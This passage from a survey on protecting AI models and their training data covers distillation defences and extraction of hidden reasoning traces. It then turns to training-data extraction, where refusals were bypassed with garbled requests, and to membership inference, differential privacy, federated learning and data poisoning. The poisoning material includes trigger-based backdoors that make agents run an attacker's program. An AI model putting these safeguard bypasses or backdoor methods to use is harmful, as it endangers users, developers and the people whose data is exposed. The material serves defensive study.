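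Copiers have already adapted to this. Proxy services mix their traffic with that of unrelated customers, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Requests that a lab relays from its own users are presumably even harder to recognise, since they vary as much as any other customers' requests. Javaheri and colleagues infer from the public reports that detection across accounts mostly works in hindsight. MiniMax had made over 13 million exchanges in the campaign that Anthropic says it caught while it was still active. Anthropic says it now blocks requests when it is confident that they belong to a campaign, but neither of its published reports gives a false-alarm rate, so the effect on honest customers is hard to judge. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the companies' efforts against misuse had seen "mixed success" and that the companies must weigh prevention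 against easy access for customers.

Refusing a whole subject has worked better in at least one case. Anthropic's Fable model has strong safeguards on cybersecurity questions, and Zhipu gave up trying to copy its abilities in that field. Zhipu turned instead to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards also withhold answers from honest security researchers.

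### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now return a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. Users still get the answer, but they have less information for checking how the model reached it.

Some interfaces also return the full trace in encrypted form, or return a reference to it, so that the model can resume its earlier reasoning when the conversation continues. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and persuaded Claude to write out the reasoning behind them. Javaheri and colleagues describe a related attack that passes the encrypted trace to a cheaper model from the same family, which writes it out. Anthropic has responded with a feature called preserved thinking, which prevents new API accounts from editing the messages that come before the reasoning, even when developers have a legitimate reason to do so.

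Even if the full trace stays secret, its summary may reveal enough to train a student model. Javaheri and colleagues tested this by asking a weak model to expand each summary and answer into a full solution, then training a student on the results. This student did worse than one trained on the original traces. Earlier tests of distillation defences ended with that comparison, but Javaheri and colleagues also trained both students with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The difference between the students then almost disappeared.

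Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already gets right occasionally, so an imperfect reasoning trace is good enough if distilling it gets the student model to that point. If a student solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a round of eight attempts has less than a 1 percent chance of including a success. If distillation raises the rate to one in 20, the chance is 34 percent (1 − 0.95⁸).

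The main experiment used a student with 3 billion weights and an open teacher. Javaheri and colleagues then repeated it with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They also used the decoding attack to obtain full traces from Claude and GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, the summaries proved about as useful as the full traces. Google had already blocked the attack, so they could not make this comparison for Gemini.

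All the tests were on mathematics, and the comparison relies mainly on two harder sets of problems. On an easier set, student models trained on expanded summaries sometimes lost more of their existing ability. The tests also didn't include an attack on any provider's best model. Summaries may give better protection against copying a model's ability to do long programming tasks, although the researchers expect the same attack to work there. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power, but a lab that wants a leading model would do it anyway, so the defence adds little to the lab's costs.

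### Altering answers to spoil the training

A developer can also try to make its model's answers bad training data for a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this as the model picks each token. The method stays close to the tokens the model already considers likely, but favours those that should harm the student's training. To estimate the harm, the developer runs a smaller stand-in for the student, which takes extra computing power for every answer. Savani and colleagues claim that this spoils distillation while keeping the developer's model useful.

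Javaheri and colleagues tested the method at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. A student with 0.5 billion weights did worse after training on the altered traces. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on traces altered at the two lower strengths had almost caught up with one trained on clean traces, and did better than a model that had skipped distillation. Only the highest strength did lasting harm, but a teacher that has lost 86 percent of its performance is useless to customers. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10 percent loss would be too much for a commercial service.

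Accuracy scores alone understate how much these defences harm honest users. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), antidistillation sampling often produces reasoning traces with ungrammatical text, nonsense words and endless repetition. The same paper criticises DOGe, a method that retrains the teacher, because its traces change topic abruptly or repeat themselves in other words. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives the example of a trace that answers an English question but switches to another language. It proposes judging a defence by whether the reasoning stays readable as well as whether the final answer is right.

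Newer methods are designed to do less damage. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* rewrites a trace after the teacher has finished, so the teacher's accuracy doesn't change, and reports success against students with up to 32 billion weights. But Javaheri and colleagues' attack relies on the information that such a trace keeps. *Hiding in Plain Sight* instead removes the few sentences that the rest of the reasoning most depends on. That should make reconstruction harder, but a person who wants to check the answer needs those sentences too. Javaheri and colleagues didn't test either method. They say every earlier evaluation they know of stopped before reinforcement learning.

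A provider can limit the damage by altering only the answers it sends to suspected copiers. The US agencies recommend subtle changes of this kind, and Google says it has real-time defences that can make a student model perform worse. Neither gives a measured result. Honest customers lose nothing unless the provider mistakenly suspects them, in which case they unknowingly receive worse answers. The agencies also report that copiers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, and a copier who finds one can switch to another account.

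### Marks that a copy inherits

A developer might also make its model slightly more likely to produce certain word sequences, so that another model trained on its answers does the same. Anyone could test a rival's published model for this pattern, so it could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the accuser's private logs. If the effect is weak, honest users should hardly notice it.

Such marks are vulnerable because they depend on wording. Javaheri and colleagues note that patterns hidden in generated text often disappear when someone rephrases it, as research on text watermarks has found. Their own attack rewrites every summary in a uniform style before expanding it. They do this only to make the text easier to process, but it would probably also remove a mark, though they didn't test this. A mark that survived could still mislead an investigator. People post chatbot answers all over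 the web, and a developer that trained on enough of those pages might reproduce the mark in its own model without ever querying the teacher model.

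## Keeping training data from being stolen or leaked

A thief can steal training data by copying the stored files, or by prompting the trained model and collecting the memorised passages it outputs. Encryption and access limits protect only the stored files.

The private records and specially written examples a thief may want are often small, so egress limits protect them less well than they protect weights. A hundred thousand patient records of 10 kilobytes each total 1 gigabyte. In Brown and colleagues' text-only scenario, a thief can smuggle out 600 megabytes a day, so stealing these records would take less than two days, compared with 6,000 days for an uncompressed frontier model.

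### Guarding the stored files

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, sets out ten steps for organisations that use AI in their daily work. Some of them deal with tampering. The main steps against theft are:

- Classify the data by sensitivity and restrict access accordingly. An AI system's output should generally get the same classification as its input.
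- Encrypt the data in storage, in transit and during processing. The agencies call AES-256 the usual standard.
- Store it on devices whose encryption modules meet FIPS 140-3, a US government standard.
- Process sensitive data in secure enclaves.
- Replace personal details with realistic invented ones, a technique known as masking.
- Erase drives before reusing or discarding them, either by overwriting them or by destroying the key to their encrypted contents.

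The agencies don't estimate what these steps cost or how much they hinder a thief. A thief who finds the files encrypted will look for the key or for an employee who is allowed to use it. Encryption during training also makes training slower, by 10 to 13 percent in Asad and Grunseid's tests on one server. Masking still helps after a thief gets readable files, and it keeps the real details out of the model. But the model can't learn anything that depends on those details, and the remaining data may still identify someone, such as a patient with a rare disease in a small town.

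### Finding out whether a record was in the training set

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether the developer trained on it. The answer can be sensitive in itself. If a clinic trained a model only on its HIV patients, anyone whose record was in the training set has HIV.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the original method. The attacker trains several imitations of the model, some with a given record and some without it, then checks which group the real model resembles more closely. This works poorly on large language models because they are trained on an enormous number of records, only a few times each, so any one record has little effect on the model.

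In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tested one of the strongest attacks for determining whether a record was in a model's training data, using models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. In practical settings, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7, which means that given one record from the training set and one from outside it, the attack would pick the training record less than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is an average, so a few unusual records may be much easier to identify. Because the attack needs many extra models for comparison, it would be extremely expensive against a frontier model. Cheaper attacks that skip this step give unreliable results.

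Newer attacks combine weak evidence from many records to test whether a developer trained on a whole dataset. They are more useful to a publisher who suspects a developer trained on its archive than to someone trying to learn about one patient's history.

### Getting a model to repeat its training data

Data extraction is more serious, because the attacker obtains text they didn't have before. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorised text. Text is extractable if someone without the dataset can find a prompt that makes the model produce it, and discoverable if the model produces it when given the words that immediately precede it in the training data. In many language models, about 1 percent of the training data is discoverable. To rule out coincidence, researchers usually count only matches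 of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

Nasr and colleagues extracted over 10,000 memorised training examples from gpt-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model that then ran ChatGPT, for $200 in query fees, or about 2 cents each. The model seemed to have memorised almost nothing under normal prompting. When prompted to repeat a single word forever, however, it eventually stopped responding like a chatbot and produced ordinary web text, and it output training data 150 times as often as normal. The researchers identified the memorised examples by comparing the output with 9 terabytes of text from the web. The attack didn't work on any other commercial model they tried, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it.

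Even RAND's weakest class of attacker could afford $200. But the researchers also needed the 9 terabytes of known text to tell genuine passages from invented ones. Someone looking for private records has no such collection and may not know which names and numbers in an answer are real.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) shows that one short prompt can get Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published, to reproduce the whole of the first Harry Potter novel, which it had heavily memorised.

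Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried something similar on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more. When a model refused, they sent randomly misspelled and reordered versions of the request until one worked. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. The table shows their best results for the first Harry Potter novel.

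| Model | Altered requests before one worked | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the follow-up requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most attempts recovered 10 percent or less, even though the researchers chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorised. As a check, they tried the attack on a novel published after all four models had finished training, and it failed on every model.

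A copy of the novel costs far less than $120, so these results matter more for copyright than for theft. Copies of a famous book and quotations from it are all over the web, whereas a private record may appear in the training data only once. The results still show that a commercial model can memorize very long passages and that its safeguards may not stop it from reproducing them.

### A dispute about fine-tuning

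Customers who can fine-tune a model may be able to recover text that it normally refuses to repeat. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full text. They report that when the models were given summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, they reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some of the books.

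Cooper (2026), who also worked on the study of the four commercial models, rejects that figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper points out that it counts any matching run of five words across 100 attempts at each excerpt. Phrases that short often match by chance, and the summaries may give away some of the wording.

Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports much of this criticism. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, the matches covered 49 percent of a book on average, but only 5.6 percent of the covered words, or about 3 percent of the book, were in passages of 50 words or more. Still, leaks from the summaries can't easily explain the whole effect, since GPT-4o without fine-tuning reached only 7 percent coverage from summaries of the same kind. Some results also meet the stricter standard. GPT-4o reproduced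 69 percent of the children's novel *Coraline* in passages of 50 words or more.

Cooper agrees that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce memorised text, as earlier work on ChatGPT had shown. Training a model to refuse therefore hides what it has memorised without removing it. Letting customers fine-tune a model weakens this protection, and a thief who has the weights can fine-tune the model too.

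### What deduplication and output filters miss

Models memorise repeated text more readily, so developers delete duplicates before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found up to 19.4 percent exact duplicates and up to 13.6 percent near-duplicates in common datasets, according to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). The 2021 paper compared models with 1.5 billion weights trained on the same web pages with and without the duplicates. Removing the duplicates cut the amount of memorised text in the models' output about tenfold.

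Nasr and colleagues' results are less encouraging about deduplication. They generated a billion tokens from each of two versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. Memorised passages made up 0.60 percent of the output from the version trained on deduplicated data and 0.55 percent from the ordinary version. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that deduplication falls short partly because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some near-duplicates. Models also memorise some text that has few or no duplicates, according to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023).

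An output filter compares the model's answers with the training data and blocks any match. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that stopped every exact match. The model still leaked training data in slightly altered form when asked for a different style, and sometimes even with the original prompt. A filter that also blocked similar wording would catch more of these leaks, but it would block more legitimate answers too.

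Ahmed and colleagues found similar gaps in commercial safeguards. Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice about copyrighted material, and Claude sometimes refused to continue, but changing the request or the settings got around both. GPT-4.1 always refused eventually, usually at the end of the first chapter, though it sometimes accepted the same request later. A provider could have detected the attacks by looking for thousands of garbled versions of one request, or hundreds of consecutive requests to continue the same text. Neither this monitoring nor a filter helps once a thief has the weights.

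### Limiting the effect of each record

Differential privacy deals with the problem during training, by limiting how much any one record can change the model. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce different models. The definition requires every outcome to be almost as likely without the record as with it. The smaller ε is, the closer the two probabilities must be, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

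The bound limits how much an attacker can learn from the model about whether a record was in the training set. If δ is ignored, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε, which is about 7.4 when ε = 2. An attacker who starts at 50 percent (odds of 1 to 1) can reach at most 88 percent (7.4 to 1), and one who starts at 1 percent can reach at most about 7 percent. The limit holds even for an attacker who has the weights, unlimited computing power and every other record in the dataset.

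The usual method is a modified form of ordinary training:

1. Pick a random batch of records.
2. For each record, compute the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error on that record.
3. Clip the gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to C.
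5. Divide by the batch size and change the weights accordingly.
6. Add this step's privacy loss to a running total, which gives the final ε and δ.

With C = 1, for example, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is. An unusual record can then shift the total by at most 1, and the noise helps hide that shift. The noise doesn't grow with the batch, so the direction that many gradients share stands out more clearly in a large batch. Private training therefore needs very large batches and a lot of computing power.

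### VaultGemma

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights that is small enough to run on a phone (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). Its privacy guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, which is roughly 53 trillion tokens, or four times the size of the dataset.

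The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches, whereas every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy had memorised some text. Training with differential privacy also made the model much less capable.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights, not private |
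|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma to non-private models from about five years earlier. Private training may not explain all of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since VaultGemma uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) identifies false statements as another possible drawback of private training.

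No larger language model trained privately from the start seems to have appeared since VaultGemma. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, mentions private fine-tuning of models with several billion weights, but its example of private pretraining is VaultGemma. Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, so if the model memorised someone's address during its original training, the address stays in the weights.

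*JAX-Privacy* also warns that the method is hard to implement correctly and to audit. A mistake in the clipping or the noise could invalidate the guarantee while the model appears to work normally, so a developer should also run extraction tests.

### Why a repeated fact may still leak

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers one training sequence, but a fact about a person can appear in many. If a phone number appears in three sequences, removing it from the dataset means changing all three, and each change can multiply an attacker's odds that the number was in the data by e^ε. With ε = 2, the combined factor is e⁶, or about 400, which would raise the attacker's confidence from 50 percent to 99.8 percent.

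Google's sampling adds to the problem because it could include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee. For seven copies the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so the guarantee offers practically no protection. The fact may still not leak, because the bound describes the worst case and the extraction test found nothing.

A developer can avoid this weakness by treating everything from one person as a single record and clipping it as a whole. This is feasible for a company that organizes its records by customer, but hardly possible for web pages, because nobody knows which pages mention the same person.

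### Training separate parts on separate data

Some data owners will contribute to a shared model but won't hand over their files. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each owner train a separate part of the model, called an expert. Each owner starts from the same public model with 7 billion weights, adds a new expert, trains it on their own data while keeping the public part fixed, and hands over only the resulting weights. A router then chooses which experts process each token.

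If a data owner withdraws, the developer deletes the expert trained on that owner's data, which completely removes the data's effect from the model. In an experiment, removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on other tasks. Deleting an expert doesn't affect copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

Keeping the data apart reduced performance only slightly. In a test with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8 on average. A model trained on the combined data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. The public model alone scored 36.9. The researchers assembled the "closed" datasets themselves as stand-ins, so the test didn't involve real owners with secrets to protect.

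Shi and colleagues also tested whether the data could be extracted from the weights. They took the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the maths dataset, generated ten continuations for each, and counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 percent similar to the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model that had never seen the maths data | 0.1% |
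| Separate model trained on the maths data | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the maths expert | 0.7% |

The 0.1 percent comes from documents so predictable that a model can complete them without having seen them. Shi and colleagues regard the other rates as likely upper bounds for their datasets, because the maths set was the smallest and they trained on it three times. But they didn't try fine-tuning the model to extract more training data. Someone with the weights might also be able to run the maths expert mostly on its own, in which case the 1.6 percent rate could be a better estimate of leakage. For private or sensitive data, the researchers recommend training the expert with differential privacy, which each data owner can do independently.

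### Federated learning and reconstruction from updates

In federated learning, many participants train one model without pooling their data. *TIGER* (2026) describes how each participant trains on local data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them to update the shared model. Shi and colleagues say developers rarely use the method for language models because keeping participants synchronised is expensive and the model performs worse.

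The gradients used to calculate changes to a model during training can reveal the training data. Suppose a very simple model predicts a number by multiplying a patient's age and blood pressure by two weights and adding a constant. If the patient is 37 with a blood pressure of 120 and the prediction is too high by 2, the gradient is (74, 240) for the two weights and 2 for the constant. Dividing 74 and 240 by 2 gives 37 and 120, the patient's age and blood pressure.

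Gradient inversion, which reconstructs training data from gradients, is much harder with a language model and a batch of texts. Earlier attacks on text needed searches that took a lot of computation, and they often failed. *TIGER* and *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) both argue that this led people to underestimate the danger. *SOMP* (2026) presents a method for separating several texts whose gradients have been mixed together.

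Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing any individual update. In its simplest form, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to their update, and the other subtracts it from theirs.

| Participant | True update | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +20 (with B), +7 (with C) | 32 |
| B | 3 | −20 (with A), +11 (with C) | −6 |
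| C | 4 | −7 (with A), −11 (with B) | −14 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server learns that the updates add up to 12 but not what anyone contributed.

Recent papers disagree about how well secure aggregation protects training data. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) says that attacks by a server that only observes can recover about a dozen examples at most, and that secure aggregation easily stops them. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found that the summed contributions could still reveal enough for an attack on a language model. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) recovered recognisable information from the sum in tests on small images. Differences in the number of participants probably explain part of the disagreement, since a sum over a few hospitals hides each contribution less well than a sum over a million phones.

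A dishonest server is more dangerous, because it can alter the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. *From Efficiency to Leakage* notes that such attacks can bypass secure aggregation, though earlier ones worked only on image models. The server can also tamper with the finished model. Participants could use stronger protocols to check the server's work, but *When the Aggregator Cheats* says these add heavy overhead for models with billions of weights. All these attacks mainly require control of the server. Participants may not notice an attack by a server that only analyses the updates it receives, because it does nothing unusual.

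### Which method suits which data owner

Differential privacy is currently hard to justify for a large model trained on web pages, because it would set the model's ability back by years and give only a weak guarantee for any fact that appears on many pages. Deduplication, masking and output filters are more practical, although none of them limits what a determined attacker can recover.

Differential privacy suits a company better when it fine-tunes an existing model on customer records. The company can treat all of a customer's records as a single unit, and the model has already learned general abilities from public text.

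FlexOlmo suits a publisher or research archive that wants to be able to withdraw its data and can tolerate a small leak. The owner needs enough data and hardware to train an expert, and Shi and colleagues used 50 billion tokens to train one in their experiments. A hospital could use the same design, but should add differential privacy before handing over the weights.

Federated learning is for people or organisations, such as phone users, that each have too little data to train an expert model. Secure aggregation gives useful protection when there are many participants and the server is honest. A small group of hospitals should add differential privacy and choose a server operator they all trust. Passwords and encryption keys should stay out of the training data under any of these arrangements, because a single leak is enough to compromise them.

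## Keeping training data from being poisoned

Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples to change what a model learns. Encryption and access limits don't help if a document was already malicious when the developer collected it. The poisoner often wants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Researchers have planted backdoors that make a model write gibberish, obey harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, or run an attacker's program. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Other poisoners may want a model to favour one company's products or to work less well.

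### How outsiders get material into a training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to ensure that planted material reaches a dataset. One works because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. If the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 percent of any of the ten datasets in the study, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000 images.

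Far fewer images are enough to do harm. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, the model they trained on it misclassified a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. They checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used expired domains this way and found none.

The other method needs good timing instead of money. Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep any vandalism present when an article is copied. The articles were copied in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit one just before it was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this would work for 6.5 percent of English articles and up to 25 percent in some other languages. They made no edits, and expect Wikipedia's rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker below those figures.

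Comment sections give access to many more websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4 percent of about 182,000 pages from a recent web crawl. When they inserted short questions and answers into saved copies of those pages, 71.9 percent survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of the survivors passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The chance for an arbitrary page is therefore

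0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the dataset has to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comments, so an attacker who skips them needs only about 6,300 successful posts. The true number of attempts could be much higher, because Graf and colleagues didn't post on live websites and some sites block automated comments. They also found that advertisements don't work, because the text that crawlers save doesn't include them.

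### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, which earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens.

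The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger and several hundred random tokens. Digital Watch's *Study warns that LLMs are vulnerable to minimal tampering* gives "sudo", a common computer command, as the trigger. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

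To test this, the researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of its answers. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 for every size of model. Training models of the two smaller sizes on half or twice the standard amount of text made little difference.

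Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. The table compares that assumption with a fixed number of poisoned documents, using the study's average of 1,680 tokens per document.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
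| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

When an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, collecting more text doesn't make poisoning harder, though it would if the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data. More text also gives the attacker more places to plant the documents.

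The result doesn't apply to every kind of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) examines how much poisoned data worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text. It finds that the damage follows a power law, roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general therefore needs more poison for a larger dataset.

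Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that the model would obey harmful requests that contained the trigger. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. This backdoor is more dangerous than one that makes a model produce gibberish, but the attacker has to reach the fine-tuning data, for instance by infiltrating a contractor that writes it.

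The 250-document figure is weak evidence about complex harmful behaviour. Producing random text is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They didn't check whether the backdoor would survive realistic fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic describes the finding as one about "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the study doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

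### Planting a harmful action

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models to act as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the original training text, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. Because a real attacker would have many chances, they counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

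| Weights in the model | Trigger: a file path containing "anthropic" | Trigger: a rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file path is the more worrying trigger because it can occur naturally in a user's request, whereas the attacker has to plant the rare string where the agent will read it. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

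These results required poisoning 0.1 percent of the training text, or about 500,000 documents. The paper's abstract says the attack still works at 0.0005 percent, but Hu and colleagues tested the lower amounts only with the rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish study, the backdoor barely worked. The agent issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts in a single training run, again counting any success in 32 attempts. The number of documents needed may depend on the trigger as well as the behaviour, and nobody has published a test of the file-path trigger with these lower amounts.

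Another experiment suggests that some planted behaviour fades with fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.1 percent of the training data was poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured company 71.5 percent of the time, against 52.5 percent for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations cut that difference from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Larger models generally kept less of the bias than smaller ones, whereas in Hu and colleagues' tests the larger models kept more of the backdoor. The two teams planted different behaviours and fine-tuned on different data, so it's unclear which trend a frontier model would follow.

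### Recording sources and detecting later changes

A developer can start by recording each document's provenance, which includes where it came from, when the developer collected it and who could edit it. With this record, the developer can give less weight to anonymous text, or remove everything from a source that later proves malicious. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages that accept posts without a login, and separating comments from the main text so that developers can filter them more strictly. Deleting all comments would prevent attackers from poisoning the data through them, but would also remove useful discussions. Provenance doesn't show whether the text itself is safe, since a reputable website can publish a poisoned article and an old domain can have a new owner.

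A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. If the creator of a dataset publishes a hash for every image, users can discard any image that no longer matches. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces the images after the creator has collected them. The maintainers of six datasets in the 2023 study added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to the most popular download program.

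Harmless changes also alter the hash, so this defence can discard many usable images. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. Most of the others had probably only been resized or recompressed, but a strict check would discard them all. Perceptual hashes tolerate these changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

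A hash can't detect material that was already malicious when the creator first collected it. Attackers may also have time to act before the creator publishes the list. Another dataset, COYO-700M, took almost a year to build. On the day of its release, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting at least 0.1 percent of its images for under $1,000 in total. A company that stores and hashes its own copy of the data doesn't lose images when websites change.

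The operator of a site that anyone can edit can make the time of the snapshot unpredictable or leave time for corrections. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, and editors took 2.5 hours to find a malicious edit, a single edit would have about a 10 percent chance (2.5 ÷ 24) of being in the snapshot. An attacker with many accounts could raise those odds by repeating the edit.

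The operator could instead hold the snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors revert about 50 percent of vandalism within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so a day's delay would leave about a fifth as much vandalism in the data as a five-minute delay. The main drawback is that the text is a day older. Neither method catches subtle falsehoods that editors overlook, and both work less well for articles that few people watch. They do almost nothing for ordinary web pages, which nobody reviews.

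### Filtering out poison and limiting each source

Ordinary quality filters already remove most planted comments. Graf and colleagues reported that 5.5 percent survived. But an attacker can compensate by posting more. If a filter catches 99 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the final dataset has to plant 25,000. A stricter filter also discards honest text. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of a billion harmless documents, it would delete a million of them.

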